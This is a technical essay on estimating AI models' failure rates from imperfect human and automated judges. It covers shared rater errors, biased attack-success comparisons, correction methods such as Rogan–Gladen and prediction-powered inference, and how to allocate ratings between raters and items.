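Counting an output as a failure if any rater objects gives the worst estimate of the failure rate, but it catches 99.9% of failures. A team that wants to find and fix problems may reasonably use this rule as a first screen and have someone check the flagged outputs. Publishing the share of flagged outputs as the failure rate would be a mistake.

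The same arithmetic applies when testers collect several responses to each prompt and count a failure if a judge flags any of them. At a specificity of 0.97, a model that never fails would be counted as failing on 26% of prompts with 10 responses per prompt, and on 95% with 100. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) argue that such tests should allow for the judge's false alarms and shouldn't be compared directly with tests that use one response per prompt. They add that human judges may raise false alarms too.

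### When raters share mistakes

The majority vote's 1.2% depends on raters making independent errors. Suppose instead that 1% of acceptable outputs, such as correct first-aid advice for an overdose, look unsafe to every rater. Each rater's specificity is still 0.97, and the remaining false alarms are independent. The majority vote would then give a failure rate of 2.1% when the true rate is 1%. Using a hundred raters would lower the measured rate only to about 2.0%, because they would all wrongly flag the same 1% of acceptable outputs.

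*Odds Law* (2026) proves a general version of this. As the number of voters grows, the share of majority votes that are wrong approaches the share of situations in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If a shared influence lowers voters' accuracy but never below 50%, a large enough group still reaches the right answer by majority vote, but it takes more voters.

Researchers sometimes summarize shared errors as an effective number of independent judges. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

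**k / [1 + (k − 1)·ρ]**

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten automated judges compared 1,133 pairs of responses, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.206. Even when all ten agreed, they therefore provided only as much evidence as about 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) checked nine judges against the majority view of 100 people on how pairs of sentences relate, and found that the nine were equivalent to only about two independent judges.

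These summaries average over all items, which can hide greater overlap on the items a judge gets wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 items that one automated judge got wrong on a health benchmark. Three other judges repeated its wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, compared with the 27.5% expected if their errors had been unrelated. Shared errors like these can leave little to gain from combining judges. In the study of unsafe clinical actions, the best single judge scored 0.81 at telling faulty cases from sound ones, and six judges combined scored about 0.85.

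Human raters share mistakes because they read the same instructions, often have similar backgrounds, and may all lack the expertise needed to judge a particular output.

### Equal accuracy, different failure rates

Evaluators often validate a judge by reporting its accuracy, the share of its verdicts that are right. Accuracy adds misses and false alarms together, but the bias depends on the difference between them:

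**measured rate − true rate = (false alarms − misses) / all outputs**

If a judge makes 20 mistakes on 100 outputs, half of which are failures, the measured rate could be anything from 30% to 70%.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use this to question comparisons of models by attack success rate, the share of deliberate attempts to elicit harmful behaviour that a judge counts as successful. In their example, two systems have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. The counts below follow from those figures.

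| Per 100 outputs | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures flagged | 38 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Acceptable outputs flagged | 8 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Total mistakes | 20 | 20 |
| Measured failure rate | 46% | 60% |

The whole difference in measured failure rates comes from the judge, which misses more failures in the first system and raises more false alarms in the second. A reader who saw only these rates would conclude that the second system is much less safe.

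A judge's error rates may differ between systems for several reasons. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Measured failure rates have also fallen as responses got longer, possibly because judges make different mistakes on long texts. The researchers recommend reporting a judge's error rates separately for each system, which few studies do.

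Beyer and colleagues looked for this effect by running two common automated judges on 5.27 million outputs. The difference between the judges' results varied by model and reached 24%, even though all the models compared were variants of Mistral 7B. The choice of judge could therefore favour one model over another, although we can't tell which judge was wrong without human labels.

Judges also differ in which kind of error they make more often. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests whether responses respect human rights, a judge called Fanar missed about 14 violations for every false alarm when given one set of instructions. This made models look better than they were. Another judge had more false alarms than missed violations.

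A judge's bias does less harm when it runs in the same direction for every model. In Barrios and Barrios (2026), *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, two small models answered requests that came with a photograph of a dangerous scene. Three automated judges decided whether each answer warned of any risk. The table shows how often the judges found no warning, on 150 scenes per model.

| Judge | Qwen3.5-2B | LFM2.5-VL-3B | Difference |
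|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 34.7% | 64.0% | 29.3 points |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 46.7% | 76.0% | 29.3 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.7% | 84.0% | 29.3 points |

The judges differ by 20 points on how often each model fails, but they find the same gap between the models. The formula predicts this pattern for judges that differ mainly in severity, although the exact match to the decimal is a coincidence. A single failure rate for Qwen3.5-2B would therefore depend mostly on the choice of judge.

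### The human labels behind the rates

Researchers often examine automated judges more closely than the human labels used to check those judges. A prominent example is *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compares automated judges with 6,642 human labels and concludes that the judges do little better than chance in adversarial tests.

The researchers labelled 2,370 outputs themselves and obtained the other 4,272 labels through a commercial service, whose raters first had to pass a ten-question quiz. The paper doesn't specify how many people judged each output, but the counts add up to one label per output. The researchers checked 90 of the assignments and agreed with 95% of them on whether the output was harmful. If that rate holds for the whole set, about 330 labels are disputable, a large number compared with the 1,437 outputs labelled harmful.

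Those 1,437 outputs are 22% of the total. The paper gives 78% because it swaps its percentages, but its counts and its description of the scores both support 22%. StrongREJECT, another automated judge, had already flagged every output in the set, so by the human labels, nearly four in five of its flags were false alarms.

This way of selecting outputs also weakens the headline result. The researchers tested four other judges on a subset that was half harmful and half harmless. A judge identical to StrongREJECT would flag every output in that subset and score exactly 50%, however accurate it was on ordinary outputs. The coin-flip comparison therefore applies only to outputs that StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful.

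Nobody labelled the outputs that StrongREJECT passed, so the researchers can't estimate how many failures it missed. They correct the measured rates by multiplying them by the share of flags that are real. This removes false alarms but doesn't add back the missed failures, so in the earlier example it would turn 3.9% into 0.9%, slightly below the true 1%.

The study also found that when all the other judges contradicted the human label, the remaining judge usually did too, matching the label as little as 17% of the time. The paper interprets this as evidence that judges share weaknesses. That is probably right for most items, but each output had only one human label, so in some cases the judges may have been right and the person wrong.

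The result also depends on which outputs people check. In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026), one person labelled 150 responses without seeing the automated labels. The person's labels matched the automated ones on 93% of 100 randomly chosen responses, but on only 60% of 25 chosen from less clear-cut categories. The person confirmed all 14 of the main judge's harmful labels, so checking only flagged responses would have found no errors. But the person found two harmful responses among 29 that the automated system had recorded as failures to understand the request.

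*CourtGuard* (2026) describes an audit that looked only for labels that were too lenient. Its researchers reviewed content that their automated system had flagged but a benchmark's label had not, and changed the label if three people all agreed with the system's reasoning. They report changing 14.67% of labels in BeaverTails and 14.44% in ToxicChat, two public safety datasets. Requiring three people to agree is a strict test, though reading an argument for only one side may have made agreement easier. Such an audit can only raise the share of items labeled unsafe.

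Some audits find no serious problems. For *ATBench* (2026), two reviewers independently checked each of 1,000 records of AI agents at work, and a third settled disagreements. They changed four verdicts from unsafe to safe and one from safe to unsafe, which lowered the unsafe share from 50.0% to 49.7%. The reviewers could see the existing labels, which may have discouraged changes, and automated filters had already removed many obvious errors. The more detailed labels, such as the type of risk, needed far more correction.

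Borderline outputs are harder. Two of the researchers behind *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) labelled 240 responses and discussed every disagreement, but still classed 108 as ambiguous or only partly compliant. They had chosen many of the responses because automated judges disagreed on them, so the proportion would be lower in an ordinary test. GPT-4o matched their label on 103 of the 132 clear responses. A failure rate for all 240 would depend mostly on how the 108 were counted, and readers can't see that decision when a test has only two labels.

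Experts also disagree about individual responses. OpenAI reports that its clinicians agreed on 71–77% of responses to users in distress. If each response has a right answer and every clinician has the same error rate in both directions, each clinician would be wrong 13–18% of the time. OpenAI also reports that a new version of GPT-5 gave 39–52% fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o, by the clinicians' ratings.

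Errors of that size would tend to make progress look smaller than it is. With an error rate of 15%, a true fall in the failure rate from 40% to 16% would be measured as a fall from 43% to 26%, so a real reduction of 60% would look like one of 39%. The announcement doesn't give the underlying failure rates or the number of clinicians per response, so the real improvement can't be estimated this way. The bias could also go the other way if the newer model's style made clinicians more lenient.

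### Separating slips from settled opinions

So far, we have assumed that each output has one correct label. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) examined how well a classifier performs when people hold different but stable views. Their main example is a dataset of 1.8 million online comments, most of them rated as toxic or not by 4–10 people each.

They first used the dataset's 100,696 repeat ratings, in which someone rated the same comment again, to estimate how often raters depart from their own usual answer. The formula that turns agreement between two people into a flip rate also works for one person's repeat ratings, with a flip now meaning such a departure. Among comments where 55–60% of raters chose the same label, 29.1% of repeat ratings conflicted, which gives a flip rate of 17.6%. The average over all comments was 12.2%.

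The researchers next removed the expected slips from each vote. If a share q of raters called a comment toxic, the estimated share who would usually call it toxic is (q − flip rate) / (1 − 2 × flip rate). With a flip rate of 17.6%, a 6–4 vote becomes a split of about 65 to 35. They then scored the classifier against these individual opinions instead of the majority label.

| Tested against | ROC AUC | Recall |
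|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.973 | 0.827 |
| Individual settled opinions | 0.726 | 0.499 |

ROC AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen acceptable one, so a value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Recall is another name for sensitivity.

The fall comes from counting the people who disagree with the majority. Noise doesn't explain it, because removing slips raises the score. A hypothetical classifier that always predicts the majority label gets 0.697 against the raw individual ratings and 0.734 once the slips are removed. The real classifier, at 0.726, was already close to the best score this hypothetical one could get.

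The published figures also imply that a majority vote and a single rater measure different failure rates even when no rater makes a mistake. The imaginary classifier has a recall of 0.494 and a precision of 0.774 (the share of its flags that match individual opinions). Dividing recall by precision shows that majority votes call only about 64% as many comments toxic as individuals do on average. If the average person would flag 10% of comments, a majority would flag about 6.4%. The rate falls because many individual "toxic" ratings are for comments that most people accept, and a majority vote drops those ratings.

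The method depends on its estimate of the flip rate, which the researchers tested on 2,662 cases where one person had rated the same comment at least three times. Their adjustment brought the accuracy calculated from single ratings 27% closer to the figure based on each person's most common answer, but most of the error remained. The size of the problem also varies by task. When people chose which meaning a word had in a sentence, the majority label matched 99.7% of settled opinions.

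### Reliable labels for the wrong question

Raters can agree almost perfectly and still produce a misleading failure rate if the test doesn't measure what its name suggests. Barrios and Barrios audited six benchmarks that label a scene and a request as safe or unsafe. In one part of MSSBench, a rule that labels an image unsafe if its longest side exceeds 640 pixels is right 82.3% of the time, which matches or beats six of seven commercial models. The safe photographs came from one collection and the unsafe ones from the web, where images were larger.

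Better raters wouldn't have noticed this, because the labels may all be correct. On 88 pairs of images with matching sizes, the rule's accuracy fell to 50% and the models' ranking changed. Resizing every image barely affected the two best open models, so at least those two weren't relying on size.

In the same study, two people who checked a sample of 100 model answers agreed 98.9% of the time on whether an answer warned of a risk. This agreement supports the warning counts in the table of judges above. It provides little evidence about the benchmark's own labels, since one person checked only 20 of those.

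The prompts can also bias a measured failure rate. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from a published test. They judged that answering only one would clearly break the cited company policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A rater who correctly recorded that a model had answered all ten would report a failure rate of 100%.

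## Correcting failure rates and checking automated judges

A team that knows how often its judge misses failures and raises false alarms can calculate the true failure rate from the measured one. Teams usually estimate those error rates from a calibration set, a group of outputs that both people and the judge have labelled. Most correction methods assume that the human labels in this set are right.

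### Working backwards from the measured rate

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It rearranges the formula for the measured rate:

**corrected rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97 measures a true failure rate of 1% as 3.87%. The correction gives (0.0387 + 0.97 − 1) / 0.87 = 0.01, the true rate.

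Real teams have only estimates of sensitivity and specificity, so the corrected rate is less certain than the measured one. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance as

**[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·c(1 − c)/m₀ + θ²·s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²**

Here p is the measured rate on n test outputs, θ the corrected rate, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. The calibration set contains m₁ real failures and m₀ acceptable outputs. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

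Suppose the judge labels 10,000 test outputs, and the calibration set has 100 failures and 100 acceptable outputs. The corrected failure rate is then 1%, with a margin of 3.8 percentage points. Lee and colleagues' full method also adjusts for small samples and gives an interval from 0% to 4.1%. About 99% of the variance comes from uncertainty about specificity, because the judge wrongly flags only about three of the 100 acceptable outputs. Running the judge on more test outputs would barely reduce the margin. When failures are rare, the team should use most of its calibration labels on acceptable outputs.

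Lee and colleagues tested the method on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two anonymous responses. GPT-4.1-mini acted as the judge, and 10% of the human votes served as the calibration set. For six models, the 95% intervals contained the win rate from the remaining human votes 95–99% of the time. The intervals were 18–27 percentage points wide, too wide to distinguish models with similar win rates.

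### Correcting by the average gap

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need the judge's sensitivity or specificity. It measures the gap between human and judge failure rates on the calibration set, then adds that gap to the judge's rate on the test outputs:

**corrected rate = judge's test rate + (human rate − judge's rate on the calibration set)**

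If people find failures in 1% of a random calibration set and the judge flags 3.9% of it, the judge's rate is 2.9 points above the human rate. Subtracting those 2.9 points from a judged failure rate of 3.9% on the test set gives a corrected rate of 1%.

A later version, PPI++, decides how much to rely on the judge:

**corrected rate = human rate on the calibration set + λ × (judge's test rate − judge's rate on the calibration set)**

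PPI++ is the same as the original method when λ = 1 and ignores the judge when λ = 0. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, for yes-or-no labels and large samples, PPI++ with the best λ has the lowest variance any such estimator can achieve. They also prove that the original method has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. Both results assume that the calibration set is a random sample of the outputs under test.

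The table applies their formulas to the judge above. It shows 95% margins of error in percentage points, with 2,000 random human labels and unlimited judge verdicts.

| Method | True rate 1% | True rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.87 | 1.1 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.76 | 1.0 |
| PPI++ | 0.39 | 1.0 |

When failures are common, the judge's verdicts halve the margin of error. When failures are rare, the first two corrections are less precise than using the human labels alone. PPI++ avoids this by lowering λ to about 0.23, but the judge's verdicts then add very little precision.

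Better judges have the same problem. By Lee and colleagues' formula, if a judge is right 95% of the time on both failures and acceptable outputs, Rogan–Gladen is more precise than the human labels alone only when the true failure rate is between about 6% and 94%. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, had eight models check one another's answers on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Only 6 of the 56 pairings would have needed fewer human labels to calibrate the judge than to check a random sample of answers directly. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but calibrating it would have taken about four times as many labels as direct checking. GPT-5.5's answers were mostly correct, so a judge could be right most of the time by accepting nearly all of them.

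### When the corrections fail

Teams often add extra failures to a calibration set so that they can measure sensitivity, but prediction-powered inference can then give the wrong failure rate. Suppose half the set's outputs are failures. The judge above flags 46.5% of the set and people flag 50%. Prediction-powered inference adds this 3.5-point gap to the measured 3.9% and estimates 7.4%, although the true rate is 1%. Rogan–Gladen still gives 1% because it uses separate error rates for failures and acceptable outputs. Lee and colleagues prove that it stays valid when the share of failures changes, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the calibration set and the test outputs.

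The Rogan–Gladen correction becomes imprecise when a judge barely distinguishes failures from acceptable outputs. If a judge flags 30% of both, its sensitivity and specificity add up to 1. The measured failure rate is then 30% whatever the true rate is, and the correction is undefined because its divisor, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is zero. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.6, the divisor is 0.2, so a one-point error in the measured rate becomes a five-point error in the corrected rate. In Chen and colleagues' simulations with those values, Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

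Weak judges are common on real comparisons. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 predict which responses Chatbot Arena users preferred, and the judges' sensitivity and specificity summed to between 1.14 and 1.46. With 10% of the votes used for calibration, 90% intervals were 27–30 points wide on average from PPI++ and 76–96 points wide from Rogan–Gladen. The Rogan–Gladen intervals are almost useless for estimating a win rate, which must lie between 0% and 100%.

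Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a chatbot that takes food and drink orders. An automated quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human review found 23 distinct defects. When a judge reports no failures, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a rate of zero or below, so it recovers none of the defects.

The researchers conclude that a zero from such a gate puts no limit on the true rate. That is true of this gate, which couldn't catch bad answers because it failed a conversation only if the chatbot crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed rule. A language model judge had noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but its notes never reached the gate. Prediction-powered inference would at least have returned the human failure rate, because it adds the gap between the human and gate failure rates to the gate's rate of zero. A zero from a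 more sensitive judge can limit the true rate. If a judge that catches 90% of failures flags none of 1,000 outputs, the true rate is probably below about 0.3%.

Calibrating a judge on one model can give the wrong corrected failure rate for another. Suppose two models both fail 10% of the time, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.90 on both. Its specificity is 0.97 on the first model but 0.90 on the second, perhaps because it penalizes the second model's style. The measured failure rates are 11.7% and 18%. If the team calibrates the judge only on the first model and applies that correction to both, the corrected rates are 10% and 17.2%, so the correction widens a false gap from 6.3 points to 7.2.

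*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how serious this can be on real data. Mistral Large judged Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to MMLU-Pro questions, which have known correct answers. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

| Estimate | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge verdicts | −4.6 | −12.7 |
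| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration set | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration sets | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| PPI++, separate calibration sets | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, Gemma was slightly more accurate, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from −49 to −19. Separate calibration sets removed most of that bias, but the Rogan–Gladen interval then ran from −64 to +53. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead, and its interval, from +6 to +24, narrowly excluded the true difference.

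Fiedler recommends checking sensitivity + specificity − 1 for each model before trusting a correction. In biology it was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, a clear sign that a shared correction could be wrong. In mathematics it was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance, yet the shared correction still gave a confident result in favour of the wrong model. Similar values are therefore not enough to justify using the same calibration set for both models.

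### When the calibration labels come from one person

Calibration labels can be wrong too. In the study of the ordering chatbot, two people independently reviewed 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. The researchers concluded that in seven of the eight disagreements, one reviewer had missed a real defect. If a team had calibrated a judge on the second reviewer's labels alone, it would have counted a false alarm whenever the judge caught a real defect that reviewer had missed.

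Suppose a model has a true failure rate of 10%, and a good judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95. One person labels a random calibration set and mislabels 10% of the failures and 10% of the acceptable outputs, independently of the judge's mistakes. The table shows the expected counts for 1,000 outputs.

| Outputs | Number | Judge flags |
|---|---|---|
| Failures the person flags | 90 | 85.5 |
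| Acceptable outputs the person flags | 90 | 4.5 |
| Failures the person passes | 10 | 9.5 |
| Acceptable outputs the person passes | 810 | 40.5 |

The person flags 180 outputs, and the judge flags 90 of those, so the judge's apparent sensitivity is 0.50. Of the 90 "failures" it seems to miss, 85.5 are acceptable outputs that the person mislabelled. Its apparent specificity is 770/820, or 0.939. The judge flags 140 outputs in all, so the correction gives

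**(0.14 + 0.939 − 1) / (0.50 + 0.939 − 1) = 0.18**

The corrected rate of 18% is further from the truth than the raw 14%. It matches the rate the person would have measured without a judge, because they flagged 180 of the 1,000 outputs. Rogan–Gladen and prediction-powered inference both estimate the rate that the calibration labels would give on the test outputs. More labels from the same person would only narrow the interval around 18%.

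Mistaken labels also make the Rogan–Gladen correction depend on the share of failures in the calibration set, which it wouldn't with accurate labels. If half the calibration outputs were real failures, the same person's labels would put the judge's sensitivity and specificity both at 0.86, and the corrected failure rate would be (0.14 + 0.86 − 1) / 0.72, which is zero. The same judge and the same person can therefore produce a failure rate of 18% or 0%, depending on the share of real failures in the calibration set.

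### Correcting for known human error

Choi and colleagues extend their method to correct for human mistakes when the human rater's error rates are known. A team could estimate these rates from a smaller set of outputs whose labels several experts have discussed and agreed on. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction to the rater's measured failure rate of 0.18 gives (0.18 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.80 = 0.10, the true rate.

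The judge's real error rates take one more step. Let x be the share of all outputs that are failures the judge flags, and y the share that are acceptable outputs the judge flags. The person also flags 90% of the outputs in x and 10% of those in y, so the shares in the table give two equations:

- Both flag: 0.09 = 0.9x + 0.1y
- Only the judge flags: 0.05 = 0.1x + 0.9y

The solution is x = 0.095 and y = 0.045. Dividing x by the true failure rate of 0.10 gives a sensitivity of 0.95, and dividing y by 0.90 gives a false-alarm rate of 0.05. The team can use the judge on other sets of outputs without carrying over the person's mistakes.

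This second step assumes that the person's mistakes are unrelated to the judge's, both among real failures and among acceptable outputs. In the example, independent mistakes would coincide on 5 outputs in 1,000. If they coincided on 10, the equations would give the judge a sensitivity of 101%, which is impossible. A smaller excess would be harder to notice because the wrong estimate could look believable. Mistakes are likely to coincide more often than chance would predict, since a fluent false statement can mislead both a person and a language model.

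Choi and colleagues derive the extension mathematically but don't test it on human labels. The extension also makes the estimate less precise. Even when the human error rates are known to be exactly 10%, the correction multiplies the variance of the person's measured rate by 1/0.8², or about 1.6. If the human error rates are unknown, one label per output isn't enough to recover the true failure rate.

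### Agreeing with the human majority

Many teams skip the correction and only check how often the judge agrees with people. A judge can agree with the majority of human raters more often than two people agree with each other and still be less accurate than either person.

Suppose each person independently mislabels 20% of outputs. Two people then agree on 68% of outputs (0.8² + 0.2²), and a majority vote of three is wrong on 10.4%. A judge that independently mislabels 25% of outputs agrees with that vote on 69.8% of them (0.75 × 0.896 + 0.25 × 0.104). The judge makes more errors than each person but has a higher agreement rate, because it is compared with a more accurate label.

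A fairer test compares the judge and another person against the same vote of three people. The other person would agree with the vote on 73.8% of outputs, so this test correctly ranks the judge lower. The vote must exclude that person's own label, which would automatically raise their agreement.

Even this test measures accuracy only if the majority is usually right, which it may not be when most raters don't check sources.

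### Choosing a judge without a single right answer

Some outputs have more than one reasonable label. A sarcastic comment may be toxic on one reading and harmless on another, and a rater who sees both readings still has to pick one label. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that these forced choices can make a team select the wrong judge. If people tend to pick "not toxic" when torn and a judge tends to pick "toxic", their labels will differ even if both see the same two readings. Another judge that understands the comments less well but tends to pick "not toxic" when torn could agree with people more often and be selected instead.

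Their alternative is to let raters select every label they consider reasonable. For each output, the team calculates the share of raters who select each label and the share of each judge's repeated answers that include it. The team prefers the judge whose shares are closest to the raters'. It then sets a threshold to turn the shares into decisions, such as counting a comment as toxic if at least half of raters consider that label reasonable.

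One study compared five automated judges on Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments with human toxicity ratings. Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first under the usual method, which picks the judge that agrees most often with the most common human label. But in one scenario, Sonnet made the same toxic-or-not decision as the raters on 55% of comments, while Mistral Small, the best available judge, did so on 84%. Sonnet's rate was about 34% lower in relative terms.

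That result depends on the researchers' guess about how many people who didn't choose "toxic" would have accepted it as a reasonable label, because the dataset contains only forced choices. The 34% figure assumes that 30% would have. With guesses of 20% or less, Sonnet was the best judge, but comparing shares by their average squared difference would have selected Mistral Small. With a guess of zero, Mistral Small matched the raters' decisions on 6% of comments, compared with 61% for Sonnet. The researchers consider 30% plausible because two judges' answers implied rates of 32% and 44%. The other three judges' answers implied 4–11%, and none of these figures comes from people.

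The later conference version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, uses broader evidence from 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models. It reports that the usual methods chose judges that performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by its own approach. Both percentages are worst cases, not typical losses.

The same guess also affects the estimated failure rate. In Civil Comments, raising it from zero to 5% doubled the estimated share of toxic comments. A team can avoid guessing by adding a "could be either" option to the rating form and telling raters to use it whenever both labels seem reasonable.

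## How many raters to use, and on how many items

For the price of rating one response three times, a team could rate three responses once each. The better choice depends on whether the team needs a reliable score for each response, an average over many responses, a trained reward model or a comparison between models.

### Solving for the number of raters

To find how many raters each item needs, solve the Spearman–Brown formula for k. If R is the target reliability and r is the reliability of one rater,

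**k = [R / (1 − R)] × [(1 − r) / r]**

The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study had a single-rater reliability of 0.269. To reach a reliability of 0.80, each response needs 11 psychiatrists (4 × 2.72 = 10.9). For boundaries and disclaimers, single-rater reliability was 0.087, so each response needs 42 psychiatrists.

| One rater's reliability | Raters for 0.70 | Raters for 0.80 | Raters for 0.90 |
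|---|---|---|---|
| 0.087 | 25 | 42 | 95 |
| 0.269 | 7 | 11 | 25 |
| 0.40 | 4 | 6 | 14 |
| 0.60 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Wong and Paritosh compare this calculation to choosing the sample size for a poll. When r is low, a small change in r greatly changes the number of raters needed. The confidence interval for the boundaries figure runs from 0.051, which gives 75 raters, to 0.123, which gives 29.

Nobody is likely to hire 42 psychiatrists per response. If a clearer rubric raised r from 0.087 to 0.40, six would be enough.

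### When raters make the same mistakes

The calculation assumes that raters' errors are independent. If their errors have an average correlation of c, k raters are only as reliable as k / [1 + (k − 1)·c] independent ones, as with panels of automated judges. This number approaches 1/c as k grows but never exceeds it.

| Error correlation | 3 raters are worth | 11 raters are worth | 42 raters are worth | Ceiling |
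|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 11 | 42 | None |
| 0.05 | 2.7 | 7.3 | 13.8 | 20 |
| 0.10 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 8.2 | 10 |
| 0.20 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 5 |

Because shared errors raise agreement, a team can't detect them by comparing its raters with one another. The only good way to detect them is to use items with known answers. Suppose one rater's true reliability is 0.20 and errors correlate at 0.10 between raters. Two raters' scores then correlate at 0.28, so a team using 11 raters per item would expect a reliability of 0.81. The actual figure would be 0.58, and no number of raters could raise it above 0.71.

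### Estimating an average score

A team that wants a model's average harm score doesn't need a reliable score for each response. Suppose J raters share the work equally and give K ratings to each of N randomly chosen items. With V, S and D again standing for the variances of real values, severities and remaining error,

**variance of the average = V/N + S/J + D/(N × K)**

If the budget allows T ratings in total, N equals T/K, and the formula becomes

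**variance of the average = (K·V + D)/T + S/J**

For a given number of raters, K now appears only in K·V, so the variance is lowest with one rating per item. Rating the same item again reduces only the raters' error, while rating a new item also reduces the error from which items the team happened to test. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same result for the number of responses to generate per prompt, where one is best if new prompts are free.

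The term S/J doesn't depend on the number of items or ratings. With a small group of raters, the margin of error therefore has a minimum that more items or ratings can't reduce. The table shows 95% margins for 3,000 ratings, with V = 1, S = 0.5 and D = 2.5.

| Distinct raters | 3,000 items, 1 rating each | 1,000 items, 3 ratings each | 300 items, 10 ratings each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
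| 30 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| 300 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 3,000 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

With ten raters, the split between items and repeat ratings hardly matters. Even a million ratings from those ten people would leave a margin of 0.44. Recruiting 300 raters helps far more than any change to the split.

New items stop being the better buy when they are expensive, as they are when each one is a long conversation that an expert has to write. The best number of ratings per item is then about

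**K = √[(D/V) × (cost of an item / cost of a rating)]**

If an item costs as much as four ratings, the values above give √(2.5 × 4), or about three ratings per item.

The formula covers only random variation. Averaging several yes-or-no labels per output doesn't remove the bias from false alarms, so estimating a failure rate still requires a majority vote or a correction.

### Labels for training

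A developer who can collect three labels can put one on each of three pairs of responses or all three on one pair. The number of labels a reward model needs grows with 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the flip rate, so (1 − 2e)² is a convenient measure of a label's value.

At the 24.5% flip rate that would explain the disagreement in HH-RLHF, one label is worth (1 − 0.49)² = 0.26 of an error-free label. A majority vote of three raters is wrong 15.1% of the time, so it is worth (1 − 0.302)² = 0.49. But the vote uses three labels, so each is worth only 0.16.

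| Flip rate | One label | Vote of three, per label | Vote of five, per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| 24.5% | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 40% | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

By this measure, single labels do better at every flip rate below 50%, although their advantage shrinks as labels get noisier. The comparison assumes that new pairs cost nothing, that mistakes are random and equally likely on every pair, and that the reward model can apply what it learns from one pair to others. It also assumes that the developer reduces the three labels to a majority vote. Training on all three separately would keep the difference between a 2–1 split and a unanimous choice.

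Developers have used both one rater per comparison and several. Most comparisons in Reddit TL;DR, a dataset of summaries, have a single rater, according to *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025). *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) averages three ratings for each pair, after filtering them in the same way as HelpSteer3-Preference. Its 7,118 pairs used more than 21,000 ratings, enough to rate three times as many pairs once each. The extra ratings let developers discard outliers, which they can't do with only one rating per pair.

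### Experiments on repeat labels

The most direct support for single labels comes from image recognition. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, proposed a way to estimate each worker's reliability even when each image has only one label. They train a classifier on the raw labels, compare each worker's labels with its predictions, and retrain it with less weight on workers whose labels often differ from those predictions. Two rounds were enough, provided that each worker had labelled many images.

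They then fixed the total number of labels and varied how many each image received. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, they simulated workers of whom about a fifth were always right and the rest guessed. Their method did best with one label per image. Dawid and Skene's method, which needs several workers to label the same image, improved as labels per image rose from one to five. One label per image also worked best with a budget of 35,000 real crowdsourced labels for MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes.

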